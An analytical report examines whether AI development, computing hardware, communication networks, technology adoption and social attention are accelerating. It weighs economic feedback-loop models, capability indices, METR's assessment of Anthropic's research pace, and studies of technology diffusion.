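Construction limits the speed of the wider loop, in which output pays for more machines. Companies need chip factories, data centres and power plants, and a fully automated economy would also need robots. If a set of factories and robots took a year to produce another set like itself, the economy could double at most once a year, however good its technology became. That 100% annual growth would still be far above the 30% that Davidson used as his threshold for explosive growth. Political opposition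 could slow construction much more. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects, according to an Economist report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

### How strong the loop is now

In the latest version of their paper, published on 15 September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers ask whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or human researchers. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and prefer the term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any technology that contributes to its own development.

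They test the loop by following an improvement around it once. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score, and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points must triple research effort again, which means raising it by about 15% for each point.

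The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a newer model makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that research speeds up by less than individual tasks do. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appears to be getting stronger.

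The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. In one estimate they list, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain. Another of their estimates, 2.5-fold a year, raises it to about 18%. Research effort may also now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

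Spreading the gain evenly over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine or ten points, the loop would already have reached the 15% threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, it would have had to come within the last five points for the loop to reach the threshold. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR, 2026) call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

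Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that acceleration continued. Suppose that training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. As that process becomes cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, and the acceleration fades, as in the ten-task example. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

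The acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might get much better at improving algorithms and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the results, without improving as fast at most paid work. AI progress would then speed up while GWP growth hardly changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI systems doing research would speed up science and technology in general. Evidence of a feedback loop in AI development inside AI companies is therefore only partial evidence that output will accelerate again.

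Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They find a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but say newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues, whom they cite for this, say only that the loop seems to be strengthening and that the threshold could be reached in the near future. Chan and colleagues also point to recent trends, including Anthropic's report that its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

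The two papers agree more than their tone suggests. One is about whether the loop is strong enough today, and the other is mostly about what would happen after full automation. Support from people at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that some of those closest to the work take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't add independent evidence about r. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Both papers call for AI companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders can't measure the strength of the loop without those figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish them, while Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider requiring reports to governments and third-party auditors.

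### Why forecasters disagree

In August 2025, METR reported forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave a tripling a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

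The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, has described a much faster course of events. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence in less than a year. Lifland is uncertain about even the first part of such an acceleration, since he gives a 45% chance to superexponential growth before any effect of AI on AI research.

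These forecasts are partly compatible, because an AI system could build its successor without speeding up progress if it only replaced human researchers at the same speed. The METR forecasts are also more than a year old, and forecasters might give higher figures now that AI's share of research has risen. But a large disagreement would probably remain, because tripling the growth of effective compute is a demanding condition. Computing power for training has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to become nearly six times as fast to meet the condition.

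Whether a large AI workforce could achieve this depends mostly on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. Suppose also, as in the table, that labour accounts for a third of research costs and computing power for the rest. The one-third figure is roughly the share of researchers' pay in the cost of developing leading models.

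| Elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (researchers can fully replace chips) | 334-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |

If the elasticity is 1, the extra labour could speed up algorithmic progress enough to meet the condition for a while, but at 0.5 even a million times as much labour would fall far short. Someone who expects a software explosion within a year or two has to believe either that the elasticity is high or that AI will quickly learn to do without large experiments.

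Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in researchers' pay and the price of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. A company could measure it more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but less so if AI agents provided the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could start by asking research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

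## Whether computing and AI progress are speeding up

If AI is starting to speed up its own development, records of AI progress should show it. But a faster pace isn't enough to establish this, because a one-time increase in the rate of progress would also produce one. Computing hardware has mostly grown at a steady rate for a period, then shifted to a new rate. AI capability began improving faster in 2024, and its rate of improvement may have increased again in late 2026, most clearly at Anthropic.

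### Two centuries of cheaper computing

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus compared manual calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. If nearly all of the gain came in the sixty years after 1945, performance doubled every 16 to 18 months in that period.

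In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject steady exponential growth in all six, but could not reject superexponential growth.

That result is weaker evidence of continuing acceleration than it sounds. Suppose a technology improved slowly until 1945 and then at a faster but constant rate, which is the kind of break Nordhaus found. A test on the whole series would reject a single constant rate, and a smoothly accelerating curve might fit quite well, even though growth had been steady for the past sixty years.

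The computing power used to train AI models also began growing faster around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, so its growth rate more than tripled. The rate then stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, which is still a doubling every five to six months.

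The table shows this alongside three other series. The chip prices come from Epoch AI's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), the largest-cluster figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the new-capacity figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, machine-learning chips | to 2023 | about 1.4-fold | 2.1 years |
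| Computing power used to train leading models | 2010–2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| Performance of the largest AI computing clusters | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| New AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the remaining factor of about 3.2 must come from developers spending more and using their chips for longer. Budgets must therefore keep multiplying even if compute grows at a constant rate.

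Growth in the hardware series has recently slowed. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and Bogaart and colleagues report some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, although this isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled its shipments of computing power from one quarter to the next in 2026, which would mean 16-fold growth a year if that pace continued.

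Growth in computing power may understate growth in how much AI the chips can run. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. This could matter a great deal to a company that wants to run millions of AI researchers, but a single year of growth can't show whether the growth rate is rising.

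### A common scale for AI models

Most AI benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models fail almost every question and a few years later the best models answer almost all of them correctly. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is then

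score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025.

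Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A steady gain in points is therefore like exponential growth, and acceleration means gaining more points per year than before. However, whether progress accelerates in this sense depends on the scale, because stretching its upper end could turn a straight line into an accelerating curve without changing any test result.

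### The step in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at whatever date best fits the data. The lines meet in April 2024, when progress sped up by about 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The same kind of analysis showed a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain because the slower line begins in December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The method also fits two lines joined at a single break, which would make a gradual acceleration look sudden. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more continuous.

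In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied a more demanding test to eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used the fit to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that fits the past only because it has many adjustable constants tends to do badly on this test.

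The analysis used four measures of capability: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a coding test. Progress sped up on the first three. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to older models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. On each individual measure, though, some smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

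WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent training at that kind of task. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend. The three measures that did speed up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress on skills whose results are harder to check may not have sped up nearly as much.

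Reasoning models also don't fully explain the break in the index. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the break. Developers changed several parts of their training that year, including how much reinforcement learning (learning from the results of attempts) they used, so the timing isn't enough to identify a single cause.

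### The index since the step

For two years after the step, the pace hardly changed. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra initially scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 from August 2025, which is about 16 points a year. If progress had kept accelerating, these later estimates should have been clearly higher than the original 15 points a year.

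On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By then Epoch AI put Astra at 169. It had also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average. A pace of 15 points a year from GPT-5 onward would have reached 169 in November, so Fable 5.2 was about four months ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point".

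A comparison over twelve months gives a similar result. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the record rose by about 20 points in the following year, a third faster than the earlier pace. But the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 151.5 to 158.4. Given that uncertainty alone, the gain could be from 16 to 22 points, and a gain of 16 would mean almost no acceleration.

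OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, considers it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways (*AI #197*). A second company's model scoring well above the old trend would strengthen the case for a new acceleration, but a model with a higher score may not do more useful work.

### Time horizons and their starting dates

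METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more natural unit than the index's. METR records how long skilled people need to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's range for the 50% figure extended above 20 hours, which it attributed to a shortage of data.

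Published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two. Much of the difference comes from when the trend line starts, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows.

| First year included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter when older models are excluded, but a single increase in the growth rate at the start of 2024 would produce the same pattern, because the trend lines that begin in 2019 and 2023 average slow years with fast ones. Too few record-setting models have appeared since then to distinguish a single increase from continuing acceleration.

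Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic gives roughly four months. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but this explains little of the difference from 89 days. Two years at the 89-day pace contain about eight doublings. Lowering the last value by 20% removes only about a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time to about 93 days. Most of the difference must come from the choice of models, dates and success rate.

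The series can't show what happened later in 2026 because its tasks are too short. After the March correction, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can't tell whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200.

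The doubling time for horizons can also shrink even if the underlying skill improves steadily. An AI system that could complete at least half of all tasks, however long they were, would have an infinite 50% horizon, so the doubling time would have to shrink toward zero as systems approached that level of skill. A shrinking doubling time is therefore good evidence that AI can take on longer projects, but weaker evidence that AI research itself is getting faster.

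The UK institute separately tracks cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, the institute had found that the newest models were above this trend, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This makes it less likely that the recent gains are limited to METR's tasks. However, developers train intensively on coding, which cyber work also requires, so the two series aren't independent evidence about AI in general. A few models above the trend could also reflect another one-time jump rather than a rate that keeps rising.

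### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Outside tests miss models that companies use before releasing them. METR staff (about two and a half full-time equivalents) worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's main finding, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period falls almost entirely after the 2024 step, so the finding would mean a further acceleration.

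Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives METR's estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
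| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The figure for all developers is close to the one-third rise in Epoch AI's own index over the past year. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, but METR says it is also possible that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also notes that growth in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the increase look larger, and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

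Including unreleased models greatly changes the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. They do lie above the earlier trend line, but a year of data from one company can't distinguish a second jump from a continuous rise.

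METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Even the researchers who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

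Anthropic's own assessments changed quickly over the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

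When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The document accompanying the later Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the next day that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

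These statements are compatible because the September finding concerned a doubling already sustained, while the November one included expected progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had done so by July. The interval from the benchmark data, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to date the crossing. A single permanent doubling of the pace would meet the threshold, so crossing it wouldn't show that the pace was still rising.

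### How much faster researchers work

Measures from inside the laboratories are less consistent. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same result. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

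Surveys provide even weaker evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an Anthropic survey in May, including its small sample and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

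The share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% in August, doesn't measure speed either. It can rise quickly while the pace of progress stays the same, if AI takes over work that wasn't holding the research back. OpenAI's figures on agent use have the same problem. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, but this is the cost of the work and doesn't show how much it achieved.

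The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are more informative. The share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows between March and October 2026.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks from January to July and considered the trend flat.

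Both readings may be right. If OpenAI's newer figures describe the same kind of task, a flat trend until July means that most of the gain came between August and October, around the arrival of GPT-6 Astra. One good model could produce such a jump. The figures do show that OpenAI's agents made progress on research tasks in 2026, but determining whether the pace rose within the year would require monthly results.

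In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". The pace at Anthropic has probably risen, since the estimates from its index exceed 1 under every choice of analysis METR tried. How much it has risen, and whether AI caused most of the rise, are much less certain.

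### How to test a series for acceleration

A test has to separate steady growth, a single step and a rising rate, and it has to work on data that arrive a few models at a time. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose a scale on which steady progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of computing power or of task length. Keep the tasks comparable over time, and end the series once the best models pass nearly all of them.
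2. Fit a straight line, two joined lines and a smooth curve. The version with a break needs a statistical penalty, because someone free to choose the date can find an apparent break in almost any noisy series.
3. Judge each fit on models released after the period used to fit it. Repeat this with different starting dates and with single models left out.
4. Repeat the analysis for each developer and each kind of model, in case a change in the mixture explains the result.
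5. Check whether spending, staff or computing power sped up at the same time. If they did, the acceleration may last only as long as the extra investment.

The fourth step matters because a total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as its share of revenue rose. Similarly, when different companies hold a record in turn, the record can start improving faster because a faster-improving company has taken the lead.

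It would take about two years to tell the possible outcomes apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table starts from Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026. The middle path assumes a second step to 21 points a year, 1.4 times the old pace of 15. The last path also starts at 21 points a year, but its pace rises by 40% each year.

| Pace after November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
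| Back to 15 points a year | 189 | 204 |
| Steady at 21 points a year | 195 | 216 |
| Starts at 21 and rises by 40% a year | 199 | 234 |

After one year, a second step and a continuing acceleration would differ by only four points, less than the width of a typical confidence interval for a single model. After two years they would differ by 18 points, which would be obvious if the benchmarks were still difficult enough to measure it. OpenAI has proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models, or how poorly they predict the next piece of text before any further training. This could be useful once most benchmarks are too easy, provided OpenAI measures it on the same text each time.

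The strongest evidence of continuing acceleration would be if the pace rose again after 2026, both across several developers' models and on work that a computer can't easily check, while computing power grew no faster than before. If the pace instead held at 21 points for two years, that would mean AI development had moved to a higher rate but was no longer accelerating.

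## Whether communication, adoption and social change are speeding up

A faster pace inside AI companies does not necessarily speed up change elsewhere, because new technology still has to spread, and people and institutions have to adjust to it. International communication networks are growing more slowly than they were fifteen years ago. New technologies reach most countries sooner than they used to, but many of those countries then use them sparingly. There is less evidence on wider social change, and some of it depends on how acceleration is defined.

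### More data, but slower growth

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, added up the capacity of 60 technologies, from paper to mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. Computing capacity grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, stored information by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. At those rates, computing capacity doubles every 18 months and broadcasting capacity every 12 years.

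Estimates for individual years can show whether growth was speeding up, which an average over two decades can't. Telecommunication capacity accelerated in the strict sense, growing by about 8% a year from 1986 to 1993, 25% from 1993 to 2000 and 62% from 2000 to 2007, as broadband replaced dial-up. Growth in computing peaked at around 82% a year in the 1990s and then fell to 56%.

Growth in communication has since slowed. The research firm TeleGeography tracks international internet bandwidth, the capacity of the links that carry internet traffic between countries. Bandwidth growth fell from 68% in 2008 to 40% in 2012 (Cablefax) and 28% in 2022 (Data Centre Solutions, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*). TeleGeography analyst Brodsky reported 23% growth in both 2025 (Brodsky, 2025) and 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*).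 At these rates, the time capacity takes to double has risen from 16 months in 2008 to 40 months now. Traffic growth has slowed too, from 39% in 2011 to an average of 24% a year between 2022 and 2026.

These figures leave out some of the growth. Large content companies carry a rising share of traffic on their own networks, which are growing faster than the public internet, and they store copies of popular videos close to viewers so that the data never crosses a border. Total demand for international bandwidth is several times larger than public internet capacity, but its growth has also slowed, from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, according to TeleGeography's *Sample our Transport Networks insight*. The pandemic had inflated the 2020 figure.

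AI has added little to network traffic so far. Brodsky cites a study in which AI traffic grew by 90% on fixed networks in 2025 but remained negligible beside video and social media. Suppose AI makes up 1% of traffic today and keeps growing by 90% a year while everything else grows by 24%. AI would reach 10% of traffic in five to six years, and total traffic would then be growing by about 31% a year, still below the rate in 2012.

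More bandwidth doesn't make news travel faster, because a text message already crosses the world in about a second. Most of the new capacity carries more data, much of it video, to more people.

### Earlier arrival, shallower use

Economists measure the spread of a technology partly by its adoption lag, the time between its invention and its first use in a given country. Records often begin after that first use, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred its date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then levels off towards a steady trend, so a country whose usage curve is still bending sharply must have adopted the technology recently.

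They applied this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years, but newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries covered by the data, so the internet and recent globalisation can't have started the trend. A shrinking lag is a form of acceleration, because the same process takes less time with each new technology.

Adoption also includes how widely a technology is used after it arrives. A country may have a few thousand computers in banks and ministries while most of its people never use one. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated arrival lags and depth of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table shows what their trend lines imply for technologies invented in 1820 and in 1983, the year they give for the internet.

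| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Depth of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

New technologies now reach non-Western countries almost as soon as Western ones, but the gap in how much they are used has widened. Low incomes alone don't explain the wider gap, because the estimates adjust for the effect of income on demand. Comin and Mestieri mention other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of roads for cars, poor access to credit and interest groups that block a technology, but they don't try to rank them. They calculate that the two trends together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Late arrival accounted for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and limited use for most of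 it in the twentieth.

More recent technologies may be reversing the second trend. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies and found that poorer countries had started to catch up in depth of use. The average adoption lag was 117 years for mechanised spindles, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Lags shrank by 5.7% with each later year of invention for technologies invented after 1990, compared with 0.9% for earlier ones.

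That apparent speed-up rests on only three technologies, all of them generations of mobile network. Each generation could use many of the previous one's masts, companies and customers. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 can't yet have a lag of thirty years, and countries that adopt it late are missing from the average. The figures for depth also count everyone within reach of a signal, including people without a phone. Solar power and electric cars, which need new equipment on a large scale, had average lags of 56 and 37 years. (Those lags start from a 1954 solar cell and a 1973 prototype car, long before either was cheap enough for most buyers.)

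### The spread of AI

ChatGPT gained users faster than almost any earlier product. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after the launch, then 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Each doubling took between six and ten months. Growth then slowed. The figure was about 900 million by late February 2026, and at that pace the next doubling would take more than two years.

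Some slowdown is normal. Since Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn in 1957, economists have often described the share of people who use a technology with an S-curve:

share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the final share, t is time, a sets the starting point and b sets the speed. The percentage growth rate falls throughout this curve because fewer and fewer people are left to adopt the technology. Slower growth in ChatGPT's users is therefore weak evidence that people are losing interest in AI.

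Firms have adopted AI more slowly. On one question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If that rise is part of an S-curve that ends with every firm using AI, half of firms will use it by about the end of 2029. Two data points are too few to show whether adoption is speeding up. The share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

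The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider this gap between use and dependence normal. They argued in a 2025 essay that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, however fast the models improve. A new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change before it makes much difference. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He points out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

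Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One hospital system's tool for detecting sepsis had done well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement had to be proven on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

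AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital, even though hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool. AI also needs less special equipment and training than most technologies because people can talk to it. The authors expect AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. An AI company has the skills to use its newest model immediately and faces little regulation in doing so. If this produces far more capable systems, the authors think they could help remove the remaining obstacles, including slow bureaucracies.

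Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Even with a better model, a court still has to accept the evidence it produces, and patients still have to volunteer for a drug trial. They accept that this view could eventually need revising but don't think anyone can usefully predict when.

Their argument is strongest for the economy as a whole, because total output depends on slow adopters as well as fast ones. If 5% of firms doubled their output with AI and the rest changed nothing, total output would rise by only 5%. The survey of doctors doesn't refute this, because it counts any doctor who has used ChatGPT without measuring how much their work changed.

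The argument is much weaker for AI research and for some catastrophic risks. An AI company that runs millions of copies of a model on its own research has in effect deployed it, even if no customers use it yet. One group could also use AI to make a weapon while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy AI. Slow adoption could make this danger worse if the defenders were among the slow adopters.

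### Attention and the pace of life

Public attention appears to move on faster than it used to. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested this in *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (2019), using Twitter hashtags, Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema ticket sales and phrases from more than a century of books. A hashtag that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a drop of about 12% a year. Topics peaked about as high as before but rose and fell more steeply.

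To explain this, the researchers modelled topics as competitors for a fixed amount of attention. A topic gains followers because it is already popular and loses them as people get bored with it. When people produce and consume material faster, they get bored sooner and move on to a new topic. The model reproduces the steeper rises and falls without assuming that people have become less able to concentrate.

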